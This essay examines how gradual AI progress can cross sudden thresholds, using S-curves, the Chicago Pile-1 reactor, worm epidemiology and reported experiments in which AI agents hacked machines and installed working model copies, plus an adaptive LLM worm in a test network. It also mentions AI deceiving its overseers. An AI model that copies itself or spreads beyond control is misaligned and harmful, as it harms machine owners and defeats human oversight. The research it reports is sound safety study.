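# When gradual AI progress has sudden consequences

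## Gradual growth, sudden effects and warning time

By most measures, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown fairly steadily for several years, but their effects can still change suddenly. For example, if a fraud costs a criminal $1.05 for every dollar it brings in, almost nobody commits it. If better software cuts that cost by about a tenth, to 95 cents, anyone with the software can profit by repeating the fraud, and the amount of fraud can grow by far more than a tenth.

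Capability means what an AI system can do, and researchers measure it with tests such as benchmark indices. A threshold is the value of a quantity at which a small further change produces a large change in outcome. For the fraud, it is a cost of one dollar per dollar stolen. The cases that follow, from a nuclear reactor to overworked software maintainers, help show whether continuous progress in AI guarantees warnings that people can use. There is reason to hope it does, because a quantity that rises without jumps must pass through every safe value before it reaches a dangerous one, but it is less clear whether anyone has time to act before then.

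Thresholds arise in several ways. Anything that spreads by copying dies out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average, and multiplies if each produces more than one. A task made of many steps fails when any step fails, so its success rate stays near zero until every step is reliable. An activity that costs more than it earns stays rare until the cost falls below the return. A service copes with a growing load until work arrives faster than its staff can handle it, and then the queue keeps growing. Some changes are also irreversible, so crossing the threshold once has a lasting effect even if the cause later recedes.

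The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies, or new cases, that each existing one produces. The generation time is the average time between one copy or case and the next one it produces. If R is 2 and the generation time is a day, one copy leads to about a thousand in the tenth generation, ten days later. If the generation time is a month, the same growth takes ten months. A backlog is work that has arrived but that nobody has dealt with yet. Hysteresis means that undoing a change requires going back well past the point at which it occurred. For example, a family that buys a car when petrol becomes cheap does not sell it the day the old price returns. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall the copies.

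### A jump and a steep climb

A steep continuous curve may rise from near 0 to near 1 within a very short stretch, but unlike a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, it takes every value in between. The forum essay *Continuity Assumptions* uses this difference in an argument about AI safety. If capability is continuous, systems that are somewhat deceptive and bad at it will exist before systems that deceive well. A developer who tests for deception throughout training would then see the scores begin to rise, and could stop training.

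One reader of the essay asked what use continuity would be if a system went from a preschooler's intelligence to far beyond any human's in 24 hours. The essay's author replied that whoever runs the training could still halt it if oversight reacted fast enough. Another commenter argued that a continuous change is equivalent to a jump if it finishes faster than people can observe, decide and act. Researchers dispute how continuous AI progress is, but this test applies either way. It compares how long the change takes with how long people take to respond.

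### The S-shaped curve

A simple formula gives the first of them:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − c\*) / w))

In this equation, y is the outcome as a share of its full effect, c is capability, c\* is the threshold, and w, in the same units as c, sets how gradual the rise is. At c = c\*, the exponential equals 1, so y is one half. Far below the threshold y is close to 0, and far above it y is close to 1. As w shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the step function, but it remains continuous for any positive w.

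The transition width is how much capability must grow to take an outcome from 10% to 90% of its full effect. Solving the formula for c gives

c = c\* + w · ln(y / (1 − y))

At y = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, and at y = 0.1 it is about −2.2. The distance between the two points is therefore 2 · ln 9 · w, which is about 4.4w.

Well below the threshold, the curve is nearly exponential, and each further w of capability multiplies the effect by about 2.7. The effect is 0.7% of its full size at 5w below the threshold and 5% at 3w below, and most of the increase happens over the next 6w. Someone who watches only the effect therefore sees very little for a long time.

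Many separate jumps can also add up to an S-shaped curve. Suppose that each of a thousand companies becomes vulnerable to some attack at its own level of AI capability. Each company goes from safe to exposed abruptly, but the share of exposed companies rises gradually. Heterogeneity means differences in the point at which a change reaches each target, defender or adopter, and more of it makes w larger. The formula is a convenient approximation. Real thresholds can have lopsided curves, and nobody knows w in advance for most of the outcomes that matter.

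### How fast capability moves

Converting a width into a length of time requires a growth rate, which can be taken from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the index by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record at April 2024 and found growth of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it.

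At a growth rate of 14 points a year, an outcome with w = 1 point takes nearly four months to go from 10% to 90%, because that rise requires 4.4 points of growth. With w = 0.2 points, it takes about three weeks.

More recent scores suggest a faster pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line for mid-November is about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new model is at the top of the expected range. Epoch's staff call the score "just one data point".

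METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had by then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure depends a good deal on method. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and its estimate is 1.4 when all developers' models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this.

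Even with the scores on a graph, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, whose recent trend comes to about 29 points a year, and found that the points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The public models taken alone would even allow a jump with no change of slope, a reading that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out. Since the rate is unsettled, here is the time from 10% to 90% at three speeds:

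| w (index points) | Growth needed | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 points | 8 weeks | 23 days | 11 days |
| 1 | 4.4 points | 9 months | 115 days | 55 days |
| 5 | 22 points | 3.7 years | 19 months | 9 months |

These durations assume that capability grows smoothly, but the public receives it in releases. The step from 169 to 174 is larger than the whole transition at w = 1. If a threshold had been midway between the two scores, a single release would have moved the outcome from 8% to 92% of its full effect, ignoring the time people take to adopt a new model. Training may well have been gradual, but everyone outside the company would have seen a sudden change.

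The index is also too imprecise to locate a threshold well. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If a threshold with w = 1 lay exactly at 162.5, the ends of that interval would correspond to 4% and 96% of the full effect. Scores also change after publication. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 166 when Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke it down by subject, and 169 by November. The breakdown gave 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, so one overall number covers skills that are further apart than the width of the entire transition.

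A high score on the index does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI should manage, extrapolated from index scores, with the length that companies report from their own offices. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The formula still works, because it applies to any c, but the c behind a given harm may be a narrower ability that grows at its own rate. The index's growth of 14 points a year therefore gives a sense of scale but cannot predict when a particular event will happen.

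### Noticing, deciding and acting

Warning lead time is the time from the first dependable sign of a threshold to the last moment when a response would still avert the harm. It starts when the sign exists, whether or not anyone has looked. Within that time, somebody must notice the sign and trust it, somebody with authority must decide what to do, and the measure must take effect.

Steady growth can go unnoticed until shortly before it has large effects. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, and a few hours later it covers the whole dish. When the bacteria cover 1% of the dish, they are fewer than seven doublings, and so less than seven hours, from covering all of it.

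Noticing a change also takes time, even when people are looking hard. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, which is about as long as the full transition takes at w = 1 and 14 points a year. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay did no known harm, but it gives a realistic figure for how long an outside judgement can lag behind the system it concerns.

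An invented timetable shows how the parts add up. The outcome has w = 1, capability grows by 14 points a year, and nobody can avert the harm once the effect reaches half its full size. Day 0 is when the effect reaches 10% of its full size and a dependable sign first appears in the data.

| Day | Event | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sign exists; nobody has seen it | 10% |
| 30 | An agency publishes its monthly figures, and an analyst spots the rise | 26% |
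| 37 | A second source confirms it | 31% |
| 51 | A committee meets and orders a countermeasure | 44% |
| 57 | Last moment when a response would avert the harm | 50% |
| 79 | The countermeasure takes effect | 70% |

The warning was real, the analyst read it correctly, and the committee acted within two weeks, but the measure still took effect 22 days late. If the committee had decided on the spot, the measure would have taken effect on day 65, which was also too late. If the analyst had also skipped the confirming week, it would have taken effect on day 58.

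The same agency would have enough time if the threshold were wider. With w = 5, the effect takes about 286 days to go from 10% to 50%, so the agency has more than six months to spare. With w = 0.2, it takes under 12 days, and by the time the first monthly figures appear it is too late to prevent the harm.

The warning time also depends heavily on the choice of 10% as the first dependable sign. If analysts could trust a reading of 1%, the agency in the timetable would gain about 62 days and finish with about 40 to spare. But small readings are hard to tell from noise, and an agency that acts on all of them will often act unnecessarily. At w = 0.2, even a trustworthy sign at 1% comes only 24 days before the halfway point, and this agency needs 28 days just to put its countermeasure into effect.

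## The first nuclear reactor as a model for AI

The agency in that timetable acted too late because it learned about the threshold only from its effects. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, worked out where the threshold lay before they reached it, deliberately took the reactor slightly past it, and then brought it back below. Writers on AI often use this reactor to show how smooth growth can have sudden consequences, but they disagree about what it implies.

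A uranium atom that absorbs a neutron may split and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leaves in the next generation, making it the reproduction number R for neutrons. As with R, the threshold is 1, and physicists call a reactor at k = 1 critical. Some neutrons escape through the reactor's surface, but a bigger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so k rises smoothly as builders add material.

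Enrico Fermi's group built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. It was a pile of about 40,000 graphite bricks, many containing lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports that any one of the strips was enough to do this.

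### 2 December 1942

*The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982) includes an account by Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell, who interviewed more than a dozen of the 43 people present. During the morning, George Weil pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron counters clicked faster until their rate levelled off, and Fermi pointed out beforehand where the trace on the chart would stop. An automatic safety rod then slammed into the pile because the group had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

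In the afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi told the project's director, "It will not level off." The counters kept speeding up. Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution in case the rods failed. Neither precaution was needed. The reaction ran for 28 minutes and stopped when a rod went back in.

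*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the activity doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. That makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. Fermi's own report gives a faster rate. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the activity doubled roughly every minute. Part of the last rod may still have been in the pile during the run, which would explain the slower figure. The length of the run is also uncertain. A footnote in the Department of Energy's history moves the start from 3:25 to 3:36 p.m., so if the run ended at 3:53, as the same history has it, it lasted only 17 minutes. The 16,000 is therefore an estimate. The power at the end was only about half a watt.

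### Counting neutrons below the threshold

Fermi could predict the crossing because a pile below the threshold already gives a usable signal. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Each of them leaves k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, so the total that descends from one neutron, including itself, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the pile multiplies its natural neutrons by 10, at 0.99 by 100, and at 0.999 by 1,000. The neutron count rises so steeply near k = 1 that it is hard to extrapolate. One divided by the count is much easier to extrapolate because it falls steadily to zero at k = 1.

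Every night during construction, the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The count at the centre also depends on the pile's size, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. If the material had exactly replaced its neutrons, apart from losses at the surface, this ratio would have stayed constant. Instead it fell:

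| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

Fermi plotted the ratio and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. A cruder forecast, a straight line through the ratios at layers 29 and 36, reaches zero near layer 49, seven layers too early. A line through layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56. The early forecast errs on the safe side, since anyone who relied on it would have become careful too soon.

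The group had also built thirty smaller piles, none of them big enough to go critical. The U.S. Department of Energy history credits Fermi with predicting the critical point almost to the exact brick, days in advance. Well before the 56th layer, his group put cadmium strips into the pile and took them out only once a day, to measure. They thus had several days' warning, and their countermeasure, pushing a strip back in, took seconds.

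However, the count takes longer to settle as k rises towards 1, so anyone who reads it too early will underestimate how close the pile is to critical. With one of the control rods a centimetre from its critical position, Fermi found that the count changed on a time scale of about four hours. On 2 December he waited for the trace to level off before ordering the next step.

### Delayed neutrons

Most of the neutrons from a split appear immediately. In a reactor with a material such as graphite to slow them, they last about a thousandth of a second before another atom absorbs them, according to Craig (2006), in *Criticality and time constants*. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily, come later. Fragments of the split atom emit them as they decay, on average 12.5 seconds afterwards. These are the delayed neutrons, and the others are called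 prompt neutrons. The average generation time is

0.0065 × 12.5 s + 0.9935 × 0.001 s ≈ 0.082 s

The U.S. Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) uses a much shorter generation time for prompt neutrons but still gets an average of 0.0813 seconds, because the rare delayed neutrons account for almost all of it.

For k close to 1, the doubling time is

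doubling time = 0.693 × generation time / (k − 1)

At k = 1.0006, this gives a doubling time of about 95 seconds, which lies between Fermi's one minute and the two minutes in popular accounts. If every neutron had been prompt, the generation time would have been 0.001 seconds. The pile's power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and risen 16,000-fold in 16 seconds. The JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, makes a similar comparison for k = 1.001 and a shorter prompt lifetime. In one second, the reactor's power rises by 1.2% with delayed neutrons and multiplies by about 22,000 without them.

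Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while the chain depends on them. In Chicago, each neutron produced on average 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, prompt neutrons, so the chain would have died out without the delayed ones. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt criticality. The pile's k of 1.0006 was about a tenth of the way from 1 to that threshold. For plutonium-239 the delayed share is 0.21%, according to the handbook's page on *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, so a plutonium reactor has only about a third of that margin.

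The growth rate can be followed across the margin with a standard approximation that treats all delayed neutrons as one group:

k − 1 ≈ 0.001 · g + 0.0065 · g / (g + 0.08)

Here g is the growth rate per second, and the doubling time is 0.693 / g. The 0.08 is one divided by the 12.5-second delay.

| k | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 86 seconds |
| 1.003 | 11 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1 second |
| 1.01 | 0.2 seconds |
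| 1.02 | 0.05 seconds |

The growth rate in this table never jumps. It varies in a regular way on both sides of prompt criticality, which "does not signal a dramatic change in neutron behavior", according to the handbook's page on the *Stable Period Equation*. For an operator, though, the difference is enormous. At k = 1.0006, the operator has more than a minute to notice a doubling and push in a rod, whereas at k = 1.01 the power doubles five times in the first second.

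*If Anyone Builds It* says that a reactor that goes 0.65% too far explodes. This is roughly right for a reactor like Chicago Pile-1, but too strong as a general rule. The usual result is damage from a very fast surge in power, and some research reactors, called TRIGA reactors, go prompt critical on purpose in short pulses. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, attributes this ability to their specially designed fuel.

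Fermi knew the margin about half a year before he started the pile, because physicists had measured the delayed neutrons in May 1942 by bombarding uranium with neutrons from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Smyth documents the measurement in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project.

### The dispute over AI

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI probably has thresholds of this kind and that nobody knows where they are. Their main evidence is a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but have much the same parts. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. If a smooth change in brains produced such a gap, they reason, a smooth change in AI could too. Their wider case does not depend on a sudden leap, because they think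 AI that overtook people slowly would be just as deadly. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would leave people less time to react.

They argue that Fermi's understanding kept Chicago safe, since the site had few of the safeguards a modern inspector would demand. Their example of incomplete understanding is the Castle Bravo bomb test. The bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they had assumed that one type of lithium in the fuel would not react. If a similar unknown effect had pushed the Chicago pile from k = 1.0006 to 1.02 as its activity rose, the doubling time would have fallen from over a minute to a twentieth of a second. They think people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood neutrons.

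Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead expects the world to change a great deal before the most powerful kind of AI arrives. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Slightly less capable AI would already transform the economy and give armies almost as much new power. Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage, and he and Christiano then debated it online in September 2021.

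Christiano's "slow takeoff" could still be fast by ordinary standards. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a gradual takeoff and estimated that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

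The history of nuclear physics partly supports each side. Fermi's thirty smaller piles were weaker versions of the reactor, and they taught his group a great deal. But they produced no useful power, so anyone who looked only for practical effects would have seen nothing before December 1942. The bomb was harder to study in advance. Smyth records that a small-scale atomic explosion was impossible even as an experiment, because no explosion occurs below a certain mass, and this made the project's theorists unusually important.

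Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether the weaker versions do something that people can notice and, ideally, will pay for. AI systems have sold well despite obvious faults, which supports his argument about general usefulness. Their sales are weaker evidence about abilities that no company sells and few people test, such as deceiving the people who oversee a system.

### Two different nuclear jumps

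The pile's threshold is easy to confuse with the sudden jump in the power of explosives. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that no explosive in 1940 was even twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. This jump came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength to use along the way. The pile's behaviour explains very little of it. Grace calculates that even if bombs had improved gradually over the seven years after the discovery of fission, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the older rate. The pile's threshold alone is therefore no reason to expect AI to advance as abruptly as explosives did.

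Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also looked at how common such jumps are, measuring each by how many years of earlier progress it equals. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, reports that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, with around five verified examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) The organisation found no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception, but it considers the question open.

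AI Impacts considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees and replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, such as science, so the gap may be weak evidence about deliberate engineering. It also considered thresholds in usefulness. If a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since their power for a given weight jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so.

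This is good evidence against expecting a jump in any particular technology by default, but it is much less relevant to the pile. Fermi's neutron count rose thousands of times over in minutes, and no survey of technological progress would list that as a discontinuity, because reactor technology did not change in those minutes. AI Impacts accepts that AI which improves itself could look like a jump from outside even if each step were only slightly faster than the last. It replies that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate, so the burden of proof is on those who expect this one to be different.

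In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit expects intermediate systems to give researchers more than one attempt at controlling AI, but he says explicitly that continuity does not guarantee safety. One commenter on the essay added that a system can change smoothly at every moment while its long-run outcome still jumps as one setting changes. The pile behaves this way. At k = 0.9999, the neutron count settles at 10,000 times its natural level, but at k = 1.0001 it keeps rising until part of the pile melts or someone intervenes.

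The intermediate piles in Chicago were useful because people measured them, had a theory of what the measurements meant, and could stop adding bricks. These conditions were not part of the physics of the pile, and continuity alone would not have guaranteed any of them.

### How well the pile fits

One objection concerns the number of moving parts. A pile has two variables, the fuel arrangement, which sets k, and the number of neutrons, N. At low power, and leaving aside the natural neutrons, they are related by

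growth of N per second = N × (k − 1) / generation time

The neutrons multiply, but they do not alter k. Fermi could hold k at a chosen value and let N rise, and he could lower k again whenever he liked. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one variable, the AI's capability I:

growth of I per year = c × Iᵃ

If the exponent a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If a equals 1, growth is exponential, and if a is above 1, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. But a and c are constants, so the model has no threshold at which rising capability would change one kind of growth into another.

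Fire may be a better comparison than the reactor, because a fire needs the heat it produces. It sustains itself only above the ignition point, because below that point heat escapes faster than combustion produces it. A model of self-improvement has a similar threshold only if something holds progress back at low capability, as heat loss holds back a fire.

The objection only weakens the analogy, because real AI development also has more than one variable. The share of AI research done by AI could correspond to k, and people could in principle limit it. In a powerful reactor, heat also changes k, so the two variables are linked. Engineers choose designs in which extra heat lowers k and so slows the reaction. Fermi mostly avoided this effect by running his reactor at half a watt. AI that improves itself would be more like a reactor in which the neutrons rearrange the fuel, and nobody knows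 yet whether the rearrangement would raise or lower k.

Measurement is a more serious difference. Fermi could take a reading every morning and use a formula to work out how far the pile was from the threshold. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of k and no equivalent of 1 / (1 − k), though there may be other ways to detect an approaching threshold. A score on a capability index is more like the number of layers in the pile, which showed that the pile was growing but not, by itself, that the critical layer was the 56th.

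Delayed neutrons suggest another comparison, which is useful even if the rest of the analogy fails. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred was delayed, but the chain reaction could not continue without them, and this kept the pile slow. An automated process that still needs a person at a few steps, for instance to approve a training run, would be slow for the same reason. It would speed up sharply once the automated steps could sustain it without a person. Somebody who watched only the share of automated steps would see a rise from 99% to 100% and might think little had changed.

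## Programs that copy themselves, from computer worms to AI models

Fermi could push a cadmium strip back into his pile at any moment. Nobody has such a strip for a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, because its copies run on computers that belong to many different people. The arithmetic is nevertheless the same. For a self-copying program,

R = machines tried per day × chance of success per try × days a copy survives

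Suppose each copy of a worm tries to infect 20 machines a day, succeeds 1% of the time, and runs for four days before someone removes it. Each copy then makes an average of 0.8 new copies (R = 0.8), and the worm dies out. If its author raises the success rate to 1.5%, R rises to 1.2, and the worm can spread until it runs short of machines to infect.

Below the threshold, the average size of an outbreak follows the same sum as Fermi's neutron count. One copy leads on average to 1 / (1 − R) copies, counting itself, or 10 at R = 0.9. Individual outbreaks vary widely. If each copy's successes are rare and independent, the number of new copies it makes directly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events. At R = 0.9, about 41% of outbreaks then end with the first copy, while a few reach a hundred machines or more, so one large outbreak is weak evidence that R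 has passed 1.

Chance matters above the threshold too. An outbreak dies out only if the lines that descend from all the first copy's successors die out. With Poisson numbers of successors, the probability p that an outbreak takes off satisfies

p = 1 − exp(−R · p)

At R = 1.1, only about 18% of outbreaks take off, even though the worm is past its threshold. At R = 2, about 80% do. If some copies survive far longer than others, a few of them produce most of the successors, and the share that take off at R = 1.1 can fall to about 9%. But an attacker can release the worm repeatedly. With ten separate releases at R = 1.1 and a Poisson-distributed number of successors per copy, at least one takes off in about 86% of cases.

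### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm is the best-documented example of a program far above its threshold. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its growth from traffic logs and found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a technical report by the same group, put the early doubling time at 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm that infected 359,000 machines in July 2001.

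The formula for R comes close to reproducing that speed. Each copy of Slammer sent itself to about 4,000 random addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one try in 57,000 succeeded, so each copy infected a new machine about every 14 seconds and the number of copies doubled about every ten seconds. With about 88,000 vulnerable machines, the formula would give the observed doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

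A copy that ran for an hour would have produced about 250 successors. To bring R below 1 by removing copies, administrators would have had to find and disconnect each infected machine within 14 seconds on average. If owners had patched 99% of the vulnerable machines, R would still have been about 2.5 for copies that ran for an hour. It would have fallen below 1 only when fewer than about 300 vulnerable machines remained on the whole internet.

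Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved overloaded networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Slammer carried no harmful instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. The patch was the only warning that came early enough to use, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

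### How an AI model changes R

The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long and exploited one flaw. Some later worms carried several attacks, but their authors had to choose them in advance, so patching a limited set of flaws was enough to stop them. A worm that uses a large language model could examine each machine and work out a way in, which would raise its chance of success and make any single patch less useful.

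The worm has to carry the model with it or stay in touch with a machine that runs one. A model used in one of this year's experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of Slammer, so copying it takes much longer. It also needs powerful graphics processors (GPUs), so few machines can host it. AI therefore raises one factor in R and lowers another, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

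The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the abilities needed for self-replication separately. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, covered four of them: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of wherever they are stored, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. They found that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. According to AISI, models did well at dealing with companies that rent out computers but struggled to set up copies and keep access to them. AISI also cautioned that a model could pass every task and still fail to replicate itself.

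### Palisade's experiment

Within about a year, researchers were testing the whole. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave AI agents explicit instructions to break into a second machine and install a working language model on it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. They left out runs in which the model refused the task:

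| Model | Refusals | Other runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 77 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

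The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and could not do this, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers the trajectory the new part, especially the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% within a year. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the model's files across in only eight, and two of those copies worked. The rise to 81% therefore came from better installation. The targets were already too easy to separate good attackers from poor ones, because each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences.

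Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread in turn to the United States, Finland and India, with no human involvement after the first instruction. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade stopped the experiment there. In a larger series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the targets differed.

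These numbers give a rough idea of what it would take for R to pass 1 outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. If a copy survives that long and succeeds in 33% of its attempts, R passes 1 once each copy finds a suitable machine every three days. At 81%, one every eight days is enough, and at 6%, a copy needs one every 14 hours. But a suitable machine must have the right processors and be as vulnerable as Palisade's targets. The prompt gave the agents the name of their target, so nobody knows how often a copy would find such a machine by itself. The researchers think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

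Palisade's public simulator omits the search for targets. According to the website Demystify, it projects 13,000 copies in 12 hours, assuming unlimited vulnerable targets and no defence. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, the time needed to make a copy. The projection is an upper limit on speed and does not show whether R is above 1.

### A worm in a closed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines like those in a company, including servers, workstations and smart devices, and planted at least one security flaw on each. They released a worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 for its reasoning, small enough to run on one GPU. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network.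 The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

A single attack usually failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the success rates of the three stages and got about 37% for a complete attack (Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*). The worm still reached most of the network because different copies retried machines where earlier attacks had failed. A low success rate gives little reassurance by itself because R also depends on the number of tries. A copy that fails twice out of three times can still make many new copies if it runs long enough.

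The worm was slow, however, taking about five days to reach half the network. Each target took hundreds of queries to the model. At first, the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly, whereas self-copying programs normally grow exponentially. One possible reason is that only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. A copy on any other machine extends the worm's reach but adds no reasoning power. If reasoning power limits the worm, its long-run growth depends on an R that counts only machines able to run the model. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up a working model and a new copy on such machines in 69% of 32 attempts.

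The test network was easier for the worm to spread through than a real company's. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other, and the researchers installed no antivirus software. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors handled all the worm's reasoning, so Guan and colleagues warn that their spreading times may be too short. But they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, and the model was far from the best available. They withheld the details needed to rebuild the worm.

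### Anthropic's report of October 2026

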